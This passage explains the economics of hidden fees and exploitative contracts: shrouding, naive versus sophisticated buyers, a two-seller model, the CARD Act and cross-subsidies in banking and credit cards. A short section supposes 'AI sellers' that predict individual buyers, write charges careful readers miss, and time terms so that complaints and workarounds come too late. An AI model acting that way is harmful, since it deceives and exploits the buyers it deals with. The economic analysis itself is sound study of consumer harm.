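# Hidden fees and exploitative contracts when sellers reason far better than buyers

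## Hidden prices, naive buyers and the basic model

Behavioural industrial organisation is the branch of economics that studies markets in which customers, and sometimes managers, make systematic mistakes. Conventional industrial organisation studies how firms compete when everybody understands what is for sale and what it costs. The behavioural version usually keeps that assumption for firms but drops it for some of their customers. By far the largest body of work concerns hidden prices, which are charges that a buyer overlooks when choosing a product and pays afterwards. Most of the examples come from credit cards, bank accounts, mortgages, mobile-phone plans and mutual funds.

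### Ink, overdrafts and ticket fees

Printer ink is the standard example of a hidden price. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson (2006) describe manufacturers who advertise cheap ink-jet printers and then sell patented cartridges that, over the printer's life, cost ten times as much as the printer itself. They cite figures from Hall (2003) in which only 3 percent of owners claimed to have known the cost of printing when they bought the printer. On Hewlett-Packard's website at the time, the cost of printing took more clicks to reach from a printer's home page than any other information about the printer.

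Overdraft fees work in a similar way. In 2006, British banks offered current accounts that cost nothing as long as the customer stayed in credit. A customer who went overdrawn without arranging it first paid about £23 for each payment the bank let through. *Consumer Protection and Contingent Charges* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2012) cites a market study by the Office of Fair Trading, then the UK's consumer regulator, which found that these charges made up more than 30% of current-account revenue. Over three-quarters of accounts incurred none that year, while about 1.4 million customers paid more than £500 each.

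Some sellers reveal a mandatory fee only at checkout, a practice called drip pricing. In *Price Salience and Product Choice*, Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed a large field experiment on the ticket site StubHub that compared showing fees upfront with showing them late. Users who did not see the fees upfront spent about 21% more and were 14% more likely to complete a purchase. Early disclosure led people to buy fewer and worse tickets, and the drop in quality explained at least 28% of the lost revenue.

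In all of these cases, the buyer compares sellers on one number and pays a larger one. The *headline price* is the part of the price that every buyer notices and compares, such as the price of the printer, the zero price of the free account or the face price of the ticket. The *additional price* is a charge that naive buyers ignore when choosing but pay after buying. A *naive buyer* does not foresee the additional price, or mispredicts their own later behaviour and so does not expect to owe it. A *sophisticated buyer* foresees it and avoids it where possible. The *naive share* is the fraction of buyers in a market who are naive. *Shrouding* means keeping a fee or another attribute out of buyers' attention, and *unshrouding* means drawing their attention to it. Gabaix and Laibson use "shrouded" only for what a firm could reveal at almost no cost.

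Buyers can avoid only some hidden charges. A printer owner can print drafts in black and white, and a bank customer can keep a cushion in the account, but nobody can buy the StubHub ticket without the fee. Gabaix and Laibson call avoidable charges add-ons and unavoidable ones surcharges. Foresight about a surcharge only helps a buyer compare totals or walk away. The StubHub fee was also just mildly hidden, since buyers saw the full total before paying, which makes an effect of 21% rather striking.

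### Why hiding a price should not work

A sensible buyer will wonder what a firm has left out, so the firm may have less reason to hide a fee than it seems.

Five sellers are identical except that they charge fees of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and each can publish its fee for free. A buyer who knows only the range expects a seller with no published fee to charge the average, 20. The sellers charging 0 and 10 publish because buyers would otherwise overestimate their fees. A buyer who works this out expects any seller with no published fee to charge 20, 30 or 40, an average of 30, so the seller charging 20 publishes too. The average then rises to 35, and the seller charging 30 publishes. Only the seller charging 40 has nothing to gain from publishing, and by then every buyer knows that a seller with no published fee charges 40.

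Rational buyers expect the worst of a seller that hides a price, so the seller gains nothing by hiding it. Grossman and Milgrom set out arguments of this form in 1981. Gabaix and Laibson show that the reasoning also applies when firms choose their fees, so all firms disclose in equilibrium if every buyer is rational.

Heidhues and Kőszegi (2018), in the survey *Behavioral Industrial Organization*, reverse the argument. If firms strictly prefer to hide part of the price, some of their buyers must be failing to infer that hidden prices are high, so the hiding is indirect evidence of naivete. This reasoning holds only where the price is easy to disclose. A hotel would struggle to convey in an advertisement that its restaurant is slightly less overpriced than the one across the road, and for that reason even rational guests may end up paying high restaurant prices. A high add-on price therefore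 proves little by itself, but it is better evidence of naivete if the firm could have printed it in its advertisement and did not.

There is also direct evidence that people fail to draw the inference. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which an informed player chose whether to disclose information to a second player, who then acted. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts. Many of the second players were not suspicious enough when information was withheld, at least without repeated feedback. People may therefore learn with enough feedback, but someone who takes out a mortgage twice in a lifetime gets very little.

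Shoppers outside the laboratory behave similarly. Mathios (2000), discussed by Heidhues and Kőszegi, studied American salad dressings before and after a law made fat labels compulsory. Before the law, many makers of low-fat dressings labelled them voluntarily. If shoppers were rational, every maker except that of the fattest dressing should have done the same, but the unlabelled dressings varied considerably in fat. Once labels became compulsory, shoppers bought less of the fattest dressings, so they had evidently not been assuming the worst about unlabelled ones.

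### How buyers come to overlook a price

Heidhues and Kőszegi distinguish three kinds of buyer error behind an additional price, the simplest of which is misreading the contract. For example, about a quarter of the British customers who incurred an overdraft charge in 2006 said they had not known beforehand that such charges existed.

Other buyers understand the contract but mispredict their own use of it. In Grubb (2009), mobile phone customers underestimate how much their calling varies, and providers respond with plans whose price climbs steeply once the customer uses up an allowance. Suppose a plan includes 500 minutes a month, and a customer expects to use 400 every month but alternates between 200 and 600. The forecast is right on average, but the customer pays a penalty every other month. Bank customers make the same error with overdrafts. When the Office of Fair Trading's survey asked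 customers why they had last gone over their limit, only 24% gave answers amounting to plain overspending or a deliberate choice. The rest had forgotten a payment, not checked the account or got the timing wrong.

The third kind of mistake is statistical. Spiegler (2006) imagines healers whose treatments do nothing. Patients hear one anecdote about each healer and one about going without treatment, and they assume each option always turns out as it did in the anecdote. If half of all patients recover anyway and there is only one healer, a quarter of patients will hear of a success with the healer and a failure without, and will pay for a worthless treatment. These patients misjudge the product's value, not its price. Heidhues and Kőszegi point out that the two mistakes are equivalent for most purposes, because in both cases the buyer overestimates the net gain from buying and the firm profits,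 whether through lower costs, extra sales or a fee.

Heidhues and Kőszegi say they often meet the objection, in seminars and referee reports, that firms in developed economies must disclose their prices, so buyers cannot systematically underestimate them. They reply that "whether a disclosed price is an understood price is an empirical question." Mutual-fund investors do not fully understand management fees despite disclosure rules, though they understand upfront charges better. British overdraft fees were a few clicks away on any bank's website, yet two-thirds of customers in the survey said they did not know them. The banks had noticed this, and one wrote in an internal document that raising these charges would hurt its marketing position less than changing the interest it paid on balances, because the charges were less visible.

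Armstrong and Vickers caution that most customers never pay an overdraft charge, so it is not necessarily surprising that most cannot quote one. Not knowing a price can be rational, so an uninformed buyer may not be naive.

*Search and Ripoff Externalities* (Armstrong, 2015) distinguishes two ways of being savvy. A buyer may know the prices and qualities on offer, or may understand the game that sellers are playing. A buyer with only the second kind of knowledge cannot see the fee but can work out what sellers have reason to charge. Such a buyer stays out of the market if they expect to be worse off by entering it, whereas a naive buyer may enter and end up worse off.

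Armstrong and Vickers consider an extreme version of the uninformed case, in which nobody finds the small print worth reading but everyone reasons correctly about it. Every bank then sets the highest overdraft charge it can, and every customer expects this and takes care never to go overdrawn. The banks collect nothing from the charge, and the customers lose only the effort of being careful. Real banks collected a great deal from overdraft charges, which is hard to explain if customers were uninformed but reasoned correctly.

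### From credit cards to a general model

Economists developed the idea largely by studying credit cards. Ausubel (1991), in *The Failure of Competition in the Credit Card Market*, asked why card lending stayed so profitable in a market with some 4,000 firms, and suggested that people choose cards without taking into account that they will very probably pay interest.

Ellison (2005), in *A Model of Add-on Pricing*, started from rational buyers. Hotel guests know that minibars are expensive without seeing the price list before booking, but they wouldn't notice if one hotel cut the price of a Coke from $3 to $2. This can lead to high add-on prices and even raise profits. But if advertising is free, a firm does better by advertising a slightly cheaper add-on and taking its rival's best customers, so rational buyers alone did not explain why firms didn't advertise add-on prices when they easily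 could. Ellison therefore sketched a second possibility. Suppose Hertz advertised a car in Florida at $97 a week and added that full insurance was available for a little less than its usual $244. Some customers would discover that their own policy already covered them, and others would decide not to rent a car. Hertz might lose more from alerting these customers than it gained from the rest.

Gabaix and Laibson turned that sketch into a full model a year later. Their "myopic" buyers ignore the add-on when choosing the main product. If enough buyers are myopic, sellers keep hiding the add-on's price ("shrouding"), even when they have many competitors and advertising is free. Heidhues and Kőszegi later generalised the framework so that a single additional price could represent any of the mistakes above.

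### The market

Two sellers are at opposite ends of a line of length 1, with buyers distributed evenly between them. Each buyer wants at most one unit, which is worth v to them and costs c to supply. A buyer at point y who buys from the seller at point l incurs an inconvenience of t|y − l|, where distance can represent taste as well as geography. The parameter t measures market power. When t is large, a seller can raise its price without losing many customers. When t is zero, the products are interchangeable and buyers choose on headline price alone.

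The sellers simultaneously choose a headline price f and an additional price a, which can be anything from 0 to a_max. Gabaix and Laibson give several reasons for such a cap: a customer who faces too large a fee may leave, complain or find a last-minute way round it, and the law may limit the fee. A fraction α of buyers are naive. When choosing, all buyers see the same surplus from a seller:

v − f − t|y − l|

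Sophisticated buyers receive exactly that, because they avoid the additional price, here at no cost to themselves. Naive buyers receive

v − f − a − t|y − l|

and a seller earns, on average, f + αa − c from each customer.

| Symbol | Meaning | Running value |
|---|---|---|
| v | value of the product to a buyer | 150 |
| c | cost of supplying one unit | 100 |
| t | market power | 0 |
| f | headline price | set by sellers |
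| a | additional price | set by sellers |
| a_max | highest possible additional price | 40 |
| α | naive share | varies |

With these numbers, each sale creates a gain of 150 − 100 = 50 for the buyer and seller to divide. Suppose both sellers set f = 120 and a = 40. Every buyer expects a surplus of 30, but only the sophisticated buyers get it. The naive buyers pay 160 for something worth 150, so they end up 10 worse off than if they had bought nothing. If half the buyers are naive, a seller collects an average of 140 per sale and makes a profit of 40. These prices would not last, because a seller who cut the headline price slightly at t = 0 would win every customer.

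The results depend heavily on two of the assumptions. The first is that sellers correctly forecast their customers' average behaviour. The second is that naive buyers learn nothing about their own naivete from the offers they see, even when an offer looks too good to be true. Heidhues and Kőszegi concede that there is little evidence for the second assumption but defend it as a starting point, arguing that people who misunderstand a product's basic features are even less likely to reason well about why a firm is offering it. Dividing buyers into two types is also a simplification, since buyers in real markets are sophisticated to varying degrees.

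### What a better reasoner could add

Nothing so far requires a clever seller. A bank only needs to know roughly what fraction of its customers will go overdrawn, not which ones. A seller could do more if it reasoned far better than its customers. Such a seller might be a firm with unusually good analysts, or an *AI seller*, meaning an AI system that sets prices or terms, or talks to buyers, on a seller's behalf.

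A seller gains most directly from predicting how individual buyers will behave. Heidhues and Kőszegi note that two buyers with the same tastes and the same beliefs about themselves will pick the same item from any menu, even if only one of them will later pay the fee. The seller therefore needs information other than their menu choices to tell them apart. If it could use such information to forecast each person's behaviour, it would no longer have to offer everyone the same f and a.

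A seller who understands the contract better can cause more mistakes of the first kind. If the seller can trace what a long contract implies in every contingency, it can write charges that even careful readers miss. Buyers who count as sophisticated today then become naive about the new terms, which raises α in the model.

Gabaix and Laibson describe their myopic buyers as analysing the game incompletely, so that they choose a printer without thinking ahead to the cartridges. How much this costs them depends partly on how far ahead the seller plans. A seller who plans further ahead could anticipate the complaint, cancellation or last-minute workaround that keeps the additional price down, and set the terms so that each comes too late. That would raise a_max, up to the legal limit.

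## When competition returns hidden profits to buyers, and when it does not

A hidden fee makes each customer more valuable to a seller, so sellers compete for customers by cutting their headline prices. A higher a_max therefore makes buyers worse off only if something stops these price cuts before sellers have given back all the revenue from the fee.

### Solving the model with naive buyers

Suppose every buyer is naive, so α = 1. Buyers ignore the additional price when choosing, so a seller loses no customers by raising it, and both sellers set a = a_max. Each sale then brings in f + a_max and costs c, which is equivalent to charging only f for a product that costs c − a_max to supply.

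If the two sellers charge headline prices f₀ and f₁, the buyer who is indifferent between them is at the point

y = 1/2 + (f₁ − f₀)/(2t)

and everybody to the left of y buys from the seller at 0. When that seller raises f₀ by one unit, it earns one more unit from each of its y customers but loses 1/(2t) customers, each worth f₀ + a_max − c. The gain and the loss balance when f₀ + a_max − c = 2ty. Identical sellers split the market, so y = 1/2 and

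f = c + t − a_max

The buyer pays f + a_max = c + t in total, which does not depend on a_max. Rational buyers would also pay c + t, since sellers would then compete on the total. In the running example, where t = 0, sellers charge a headline price of 60 and an additional price of 40. The buyer pays 100 for something that costs 100 to supply, so the sellers make no profit and the naive buyer pays no more than a rational one would.

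Heidhues and Kőszegi call this benchmark "safety in markets". It follows the same logic as older models of loss leaders, in which a shop sells one item below cost to bring in people who will buy others. The buyer is still mistaken, of course. They expect a surplus of 150 − 60 = 90 and get 50, but 50 is also what a buyer who understood everything would get. (If only some buyers pay the fee, the average total is still c + t, but naive buyers pay more than sophisticated ones.)

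### Monopoly

The headline price cannot rise above v, because even naive buyers would then refuse to buy. The full formula is therefore

f = min{c + t − a_max, v}

When t is large enough that v is the smaller of the two, each seller is in effect a monopolist over the buyers nearest to it. It sets f = 150 and adds a fee of 40, so the buyer pays 190 for something worth 150. A rational buyer facing the same monopolist would pay 150 and break even.

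Heidhues and Kőszegi conclude that buyers' naivete strengthens the case for competition policy. Moving from monopoly to perfect competition improves a rational buyer's position by 50, from 0 to 50, and a naive buyer's by 90, from −40 to 50.

The harm starts well before full monopoly, as the running numbers show:

| Market power t | Total price, rational buyers | Total price, naive buyers |
|---|---|---|
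| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 120 | 120 |
| 50 | 150 | 150 |
| 70 | 150 | 170 |
| 90 or more | 150 | 190 |

Rational buyers refuse to pay more than 150 in total, and from t = 50 onwards this refusal holds the price down. Naive buyers refuse only when the headline price passes 150, by which point they are paying 190 in total. Naive buyers therefore depend on competition between sellers for protection, because they cannot rely on themselves to walk away from a bad deal.

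### Price floors

A *price floor* is a level below which the headline price cannot profitably or lawfully fall. In the running example, sellers want to cut the headline price to 60, so a floor of 50 changes nothing. With a floor of 80, they charge 80 plus the fee of 40, and the buyer pays 120. Each seller earns 20 per sale and would like more customers, but can attract them only by telling buyers about the fee and then cutting it. As long as no seller does that, buyers choose between sellers by taste or at random.

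A binding floor also changes who bears an increase in the fee. Suppose planning by AI sellers raised a_max from 40 to 60 across the market. Without a floor, the headline price would fall from 60 to 40 and the buyer would still pay 100. With the floor at 80, the buyer would bear the whole increase, paying 140 instead of 120.

The most obvious floor on the headline price is zero, which binds when hidden fees bring in more than the product costs. If a bank account costs £30 a year to run and brings in £40 a year in charges that customers do not expect, competition should push the headline price to −£10, so that banks pay people to open accounts.

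One reason banks may not pay people to open accounts is that bargain hunters would take the money and never use the account. Suppose there is one bargain hunter for every three naive customers, and a bank offers £1 to anyone who opens an account. Each naive customer brings the bank 40 − 30 − 1 = £9, but each bargain hunter costs it £31, so the bank loses £4 on every group of four. At a price of zero, the bargain hunters stay away and each naive customer brings in £10. The banks therefore stop at zero, and naive customers pay £40 for an account that costs the bank £30. Heidhues and Kőszegi think a milder version of this may matter a great deal in practice. If people who are good at avoiding fees are also good at spotting the cheapest offer, a price cut mostly attracts the least profitable customers.

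The upfront price of a credit card has a floor near zero for another reason, which *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) models formally. People can hold several cards, so if an issuer pays $20 to anyone who takes its card, someone who prefers another card can take the money and keep using the other one. Issuers earn money only when people use a card, so they lose $20 on each of these customers. They can partly avoid this by rewarding use with cash back or airline miles, but such rewards may also attract people who repay in full every month and never pay interest.

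Sometimes a law sets the floor on the up-front price. American mutual funds charge some investors a front load, which is a fee for buying in, and charge all investors an annual management fee, which many overlook. In one survey of 2,000 fund investors, only 18.9% could give any estimate of the expenses of their largest fund. In the model, funds would compete for such investors by paying them a bonus to join, which amounts to a negative front load. However, the Investment Company Act of 1940 requires funds to eliminate or reduce any dilution of existing investors' shares in favour of new ones. Heidhues and colleagues read this as a ban on joining bonuses, and they know of no fund that offers one. In 2012, funds held about $6.7 trillion in share classes that generally have no front load, which is what the model predicts if the floor is binding.

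Retail has similar laws. *Loss leading with salient thinkers* (Inderst and Obradovits, 2020) reports that Belgium, France, Ireland and several American states restrict selling below cost. Under such laws, a supermarket that earns hidden profits on some goods cannot return all of those profits to shoppers by selling milk below cost.

A manufacturer's own high fee can also create a price floor. Miao (2010), whom Heidhues and Kőszegi discuss, considers a printer maker that charges a lot for cartridges. If a new printer with ink costs less than a replacement cartridge, the owner will buy a new printer instead. The maker therefore cannot let the printer's price fall too far below the price of the ink.

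Buyers' suspicion may also create a price floor. Heidhues and Kőszegi sketch the mechanism but note that nobody has fully modelled it. Suppose buyers in the running example wrongly believe that the product costs 80 to supply. They also believe that regulation stops 95% of sellers from charging an additional price and that the other 5% charge 40. When they see a headline price of 80, they expect to pay 80 + 0.05 × 40 = 82.

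Now one seller cuts its price to 79. Buyers think no honest seller could survive at that price, so they assume a hidden fee, expect to pay 79 + 40 = 119, and buy elsewhere. To win them back, the seller would need a headline price below 42, which would bring in less than 82 even with the fee, for something that costs 100. So every seller charges 80 plus the hidden 40, and buyers pay 120. If buyers had suspected nothing, competition would have brought the total down to 100. This result counts against the common advice to be wary of anything that looks too cheap. Buyers correctly infer a hidden fee from a very low price, but they also wrongly assume that a moderate price comes without one.

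### Buyers who respond weakly to price

Whether competition helps buyers also depends on how well they can compare offers. The patients of Spiegler's worthless healers compare them badly, because they judge each treatment by a single anecdote. Adding a second healer to the earlier example raises the share of patients who pay for nothing from a quarter to three-eighths. Those who pay have all heard of a failure without treatment. An eighth of all patients have also heard of a success with only the first healer, an eighth with only the second, and an eighth with both.

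Each healer can charge its own captive eighth of the patients the full value of a cure. The two compete only for patients who have heard good things about both. Each wants to charge its captives more but also to undercut the other healer, so both vary their prices unpredictably. If treatment costs nothing to provide, patients pay on average two-thirds of the monopoly price. But more of them pay, so the two healers together earn exactly what the single healer did, and patients as a group are no better off for having a choice.

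Other buyers can compare offers but give too little weight to every part of the price. Safety in markets requires at least one component that buyers take fully into account, because sellers return hidden profits by lowering that component. Heidhues and Kőszegi mention two ways this can fail. Shoppers may ignore a tax added to every price at the till, or they may underestimate how likely they are to buy something once they are in the shop.

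Suppose buyers register only 80% of any price, so they choose between sellers by comparing 0.8f plus the inconvenience t|y − l|. Dividing by 0.8 shows that they choose as if they registered the whole price but had an inconvenience parameter of t/0.8. If t = 20, sellers behave as if t were 25, and the price rises from 120 to 125. If t = 0, the price doesn't change, because the products are identical and buyers still choose the cheaper one. The mistake therefore increases any market power sellers already have but doesn't create any.

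### Buying what is worth less than it costs

Buyers' safety in a competitive market also depends on the product being worth making. If v in the running example falls from 150 to 90 while the cost stays at 100, sellers still set f = 60 and a = 40. Buyers expect a surplus of 30, so they buy, and they pay 100 in total for something worth 90 to them. Sellers make no profit, so nobody gains the 10 that buyers lose, which is the amount by which the product's cost exceeds its value.

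Economists call this a *participation distortion*, in which a hidden price draws people into a market they would be better off avoiding. It works like a subsidy of a_max, except that the buyers pay for it themselves. Anyone who values the product at between 60 and 100 loses by buying it. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 200, 70% of people would buy instead of 50%, and the extra 20% of the population would lose an average of 20 each.

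Fierce competition makes this problem worse because the low headline price draws people in. Some market power may help. If sellers could hold the headline price at 100, only people who valued the product at 100 or more would buy it, which is the efficient number of sales. But these buyers would pay 140, and those who valued it at less than 140 would regret buying it.

How much this matters depends on the market. Nearly everyone should have a bank account, so few people open one by mistake. Credit cards may be different. Heidhues and Kőszegi's 2015 calibration suggested that the distortion could be as large as half of the American credit-card market, though Grubb points out that such figures depend on how strongly supply and demand respond to price. Laibson and co-authors (2007), cited by Heidhues and colleagues, estimated that for the average household headed by a high-school graduate without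 a college degree, owning a credit card was as harmful as paying $2,000 at age 20.

Some moviegoers make a similar mistake. Brown and co-authors (2012) found that films that studios withheld from critics earned more at the American box office than reviewed films of similar quality, and tended to disappoint their audiences. Studios probably withhold the films they expect critics to dislike, and some people buy tickets without inferring this.

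### Ausubel and the profits on credit cards

If competition returned hidden profits to buyers, sellers would earn ordinary returns. Ausubel found that the major American card issuers earned three to five times the ordinary rate of return in banking between 1983 and 1988. When banks sold their card portfolios to one another, the acquiring banks paid an average premium of 20%, or about $120 for every $100 that cardholders owed, evidently because they expected the profits to last.

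Card interest rates also barely moved while banks' borrowing costs changed a great deal. This fits the model, in which a_max depends on what customers will tolerate and not on c. Ausubel considered whether switching costs could explain the profits instead. If they did, a bank's profit from a customer could not exceed that customer's cost of leaving, but the profits were far larger than any reasonable estimate of that cost. Cardholders also responded more to an offer's introductory rate than to the rate that followed, although the later rate had more effect on the total interest they would pay.

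Of these findings, I would put most weight on the response to introductory rates as evidence of naivete.

The profits are evidence only that competition was weak, possibly for ordinary reasons such as a lack of choice. Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan (2024) describe the early card industry as regional monopolies that gave way to limited oligopoly. They estimate that this change was worth as much as a one-time payment of $3,600 to people in the bottom tenth of earners, about half their annual income, and $1,200 to those in the top tenth. If most people had few cards to choose from, the presence of 4,000 firms in Ausubel's market is weak evidence that they competed hard.

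Card lending is still unusually profitable. *Credit Card Banking* (Drechsler, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses regulatory data on 550 million accounts, covering 90% of the American market. Interest rates averaged 22%, and lenders earned 6.8% a year on their assets after all expenses, more than four times the figure for banking as a whole. Much of this return compensates lenders for the risk that many cardholders will default at once in a recession. After adjusting for that risk, the excess return over the rest of banking was about 1.5%.

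Even that may understate how much money fails to reach buyers. An earlier version of the study, Drechsler, Jung and colleagues (2025), found that card banks spend 1–2% of their assets on marketing each year, about ten times the share that other banks spend. Banks with higher operating expenses also charged more to borrowers with the same credit score. Heidhues and colleagues expect something like this wherever a price floor binds. Sellers who cannot attract customers with a lower price will compete through advertising and commissions, which use up the hidden profits without making the product cheaper.

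### What happened when Congress limited card fees

A cap on hidden fees tests more directly whether competition returns hidden profits to buyers. Without a price floor, cutting the maximum hidden fee, a_max, from 40 to 20 in the running example raises the headline price from 60 to 80, and the buyer still pays 100. With a floor of 80, the headline price stays at 80, so the total falls from 120 to 100. Lenders and their critics have argued about which case is closer to the truth. The American Bankers Association claims that limits on card fees raise interest charges and reduce access to credit.

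The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act of 2009, or CARD Act, made it possible to check whether competition returns hidden profits to buyers. From February 2010, issuers could charge a fee for exceeding the credit limit only if the cardholder had opted in. From August 2010, they could generally charge no more than $25 for a late payment, or $35 if the cardholder had also paid late in the previous six months.

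*Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) studied 160 million accounts at the eight largest American card banks. It compared changes between 2008 and 2011 in consumer cards, which the Act covered, and small-business cards, which were exempt. The same banks issued both kinds of card in much the same way, and fees and interest charges on the two had moved in parallel before the Act, so the business cards are a reasonable guide to what would have happened to consumer cards without it.

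Fees fell most for people with low credit scores:

| | Credit score below 660 | Credit score 660 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Total fees before the Act, % of balances per year | 14.7 | 3.2 |
| Fall in total fees, percentage points | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| Fall per account per year | $57.69 | $7.59 |

Fees for exceeding the limit dropped to almost nothing, mostly because banks kept approving the transactions but stopped charging for them. Customers did not pay late more often when late fees fell. Across all accounts, cardholders saved 1.6% of balances a year, or $11.9 billion when extended to the whole market. (The 2013 working paper by Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues put it at $12.6 billion.) The Act also made banks print on each statement what it would take to clear the balance in three years, which saved cardholders at most $57 million a year in interest.

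Agarwal and colleagues then tested whether lenders recovered the lost fees through higher interest. Among customers with credit scores below 660, the estimated offset was −9% of the lost fees, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the margin of error is wide, and the study can rule out only offsets above 61% with 95% confidence. If lenders had recovered 61% across the whole market, the annual saving would be under $5 billion. The article also mentions an offset of about 30%, which comes from separate research on a cap on the debit-card fees merchants pay.

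Banks could set interest on new accounts more freely, but it did not rise nearly enough to replace the fees. Other fees did not rise, and credit limits showed no sign of falling. The estimates for the number of new accounts were too imprecise to settle much. The design cannot rule out that banks raised interest on consumer and business cards together, because the comparison detects only differences between them.

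To explain the result, Agarwal and colleagues say that a fee cap can lower total costs only if competition is imperfect and customers partly overlook the fee. Those two conditions are not enough in the model above. With t = 20 and no floor, cutting a_max from 40 to 20 raises the headline price from 80 to 100, so naive buyers pay 120 either way. Something must also have kept sellers from passing the fee income back to buyers before the cap. A floor on annual fees would prevent sellers from doing so, and Heidhues and colleagues cite the CARD Act as a case where buyers may keep the benefit of a cap. But the data cover less than two years after the Act took effect, which is too short to show whether issuers later invented new fees or left the market.

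## How naive buyers subsidise sophisticated ones

In most markets with a hidden fee, only some customers pay it. A bank offers the same free account to a customer who will never go overdrawn and to one who will do so every month, and it usually cannot tell them apart when they apply. Competition may still leave the bank with no extra profit, but the fee revenue then goes back to all account holders, including those who never paid the fee.

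### The cross-subsidy

Suppose a fraction α of buyers are naive and the rest avoid the additional price at no cost. Raising the fee still loses a seller no customers, because naive buyers overlook it and sophisticated buyers never pay it. Both sellers therefore set a = a_max as before, but the average customer now brings in f + α·a_max instead of f + a_max. Putting this into the earlier calculation gives

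f = c + t − α·a_max

as long as the result is no higher than v. Sophisticated buyers pay only this headline price. Naive buyers pay

f + a_max = c + t + (1 − α)·a_max

If everyone understood the fee, everyone would pay c + t. The *cross-subsidy* is the α·a_max reduction in the headline price. Every buyer gets this reduction, but naive buyers pay for it.

In the running example, with t = 0 and a quarter of buyers naive, the headline price is 90. Out of 100 buyers, the 75 sophisticated ones pay 90, which is 10 below the seller's cost, and save 750 in total. The 25 naive ones also pay a fee of 40, which brings their price to 130, so they lose 30 each, or 750 in total. Sellers collect 10,000, exactly their costs. Competition spreads each fee across four customers as a discount of 10 each, so the naive buyer who pays the fee gets back only a quarter of it.

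Heidhues and Kőszegi note that the cross-subsidy disappears under monopoly. With these numbers, both sellers charge a headline price of 150 once t reaches 60. Sophisticated buyers pay 150 and break even, naive buyers pay 190, and the sellers keep the fee. Competition makes both groups better off, but naive buyers always pay 40 more than sophisticated ones.

The two groups also have opposing interests in regulation. If the law halved the maximum fee to 20, the headline price would rise to 95. Naive buyers would pay 115 instead of 130, and sophisticated buyers would pay 95 instead of 90. Buyers as a whole would pay the same total, which is one reason Armstrong and Vickers expect such caps to be contentious.

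### When some naive buyers learn

Teaching people about a hidden fee helps those who learn to avoid it. It also removes some of the revenue that kept the headline price down, so everyone else pays more.

| Naive share | Sophisticated buyers pay | Naive buyers pay | Transfer per 100 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 100 | 0 |
| 50% | 80 | 120 | 1,000 |
| 25% | 90 | 130 | 750 |
| 5% | 98 | 138 | 190 |

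Suppose a campaign cuts the naive share of 100 buyers from 25% to 5%. The 20 people who learn save 32 each, or 640 in total. The 75 who were already sophisticated lose 8 each, or 600, and the 5 who are still naive also lose 8 each, or 40. Most of the loss therefore falls on people who had been subsidised, but the remaining naive buyers, who were already overpaying by 30, now overpay by 38. The arithmetic is the same if the 20 people use an AI assistant that avoids the fee for them instead of learning to avoid it themselves.

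A binding price floor protects the remaining naive buyers when others learn to avoid a hidden fee. With a floor of 80 and only naive buyers, each buyer pays 120 and sellers keep 20. If a campaign teaches half of the buyers to avoid the fee, the headline price stays at 80 and the naive half still pay 120, while sellers' profits fall to zero. The headline price starts to rise only when the naive share drops below one half, and until then the lost fees come entirely out of sellers' profits.

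Avoiding a fee usually takes some effort, such as keeping spare cash in a bank account. In Armstrong and Vickers's model, this effort limits how long the harm from education can go on. Suppose sophisticated buyers would just as soon pay 5 as make the effort. A seller who charges a fee of 40 collects it only from naive buyers, for an average of 40α per customer, where α is the naive share. A seller who charges a fee of 5 collects it from everyone. Once the naive share falls below 12.5%, the lower fee earns more. Sellers then charge 95 plus a fee of 5, and everyone pays 100.

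Small and large information campaigns therefore have opposite effects on the remaining naive buyers in this version. Cutting the naive share from 25% to 15% costs those buyers 4 each, and the newly educated buyers spend effort avoiding a fee that the seller could waive at no cost. Cutting it to 5% saves the remaining naive buyers 30 each. A government would need to know in advance how many people its campaign will reach, and few governments know this.

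More informed buyers do not always hurt the others. Armstrong and Vickers contrast their model with that of Varian (1980), in which informed shoppers go to the cheapest shop and uninformed ones pick a shop at random. Each shop has only one price, so a shop that cuts it to attract informed shoppers also cuts it for everybody else who walks in. Careful buyers protect careless ones there because both pay the same price. With a hidden fee, careful buyers push down only the headline price, and they benefit when the fee is high. (They also have little reason to leave a seller who charges one, which helps to explain why rivals seldom expose it.)

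### Who paid for free banking in Britain

British current accounts fit the model closely, because the headline price is zero and overdraft charges are the additional price. A minority of accounts incurred a charge in 2006. About 40% of those incurred six or more, and roughly a third of the customers who paid anything paid over £200 that year.

American data show a similar concentration. Stango and Zinman (2009), cited by Armstrong and Vickers, found that about two-thirds of bank customers in their sample paid no overdraft fees. Among those who did pay them, the median customer could have avoided 62% of the fees by using another payment method, which suggests inattention more than a shortage of money.

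Besides overdraft charges, interest on customers' balances also paid for free accounts. British banks made about half of their current-account revenue from this interest, while paying those customers little or nothing. If the market interest rate is 4%, someone who keeps £5,000 in an account that pays no interest gives up £200 a year, as much as many overdrawn customers paid in charges, while someone who keeps £200 there gives up only £8.

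It is therefore not obvious who subsidised whom. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2014) reviewed the literature and found some support for three possibilities. Overdrawn customers may subsidise everyone else. Customers who do not understand the costs or shop around may subsidise those who do. Or everyone else may subsidise people on relatively low incomes who stay in credit, because these customers use the account but bring in little interest. All three can be partly true. Poor customers may be among the largest beneficiaries of free banking if they manage their accounts carefully, but among the largest contributors if they forget a direct debit.

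### Who pays for credit-card rewards

Credit cards allow a more direct measurement because bank records show both what cardholders pay and what they get back. *Who Pays for Your Rewards?* (Agarwal, Presbitero and colleagues, 2022) studied 238 million American credit cards at 19 large banks in March 2019. (Sumit Agarwal also worked on the CARD Act study.) About half gave cash back, air miles or points. For each card, the study calculated a "net reward", the value of the month's rewards minus interest and fees.

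People who choose reward cards differ from people who don't, so the study compared reward and ordinary cards held by customers of the same bank who lived in the same postal area and were in the same percentile for income and for credit score. It used credit scores from a year earlier because a large unpaid balance would lower both the net reward and the current score.

| Credit score | Net reward compared with an ordinary card, per month | Paid by all net losers on reward cards, per month | Received by all net winners on reward cards, per month |
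|---|---|---|---|
| Below 660 | −$5.40 | $1.0 billion | $35 million |
| 660–720 | −$6.80 | $1.6 billion | $134 million |
| 720–780 | +$7.30 | $1.1 billion | $407 million |
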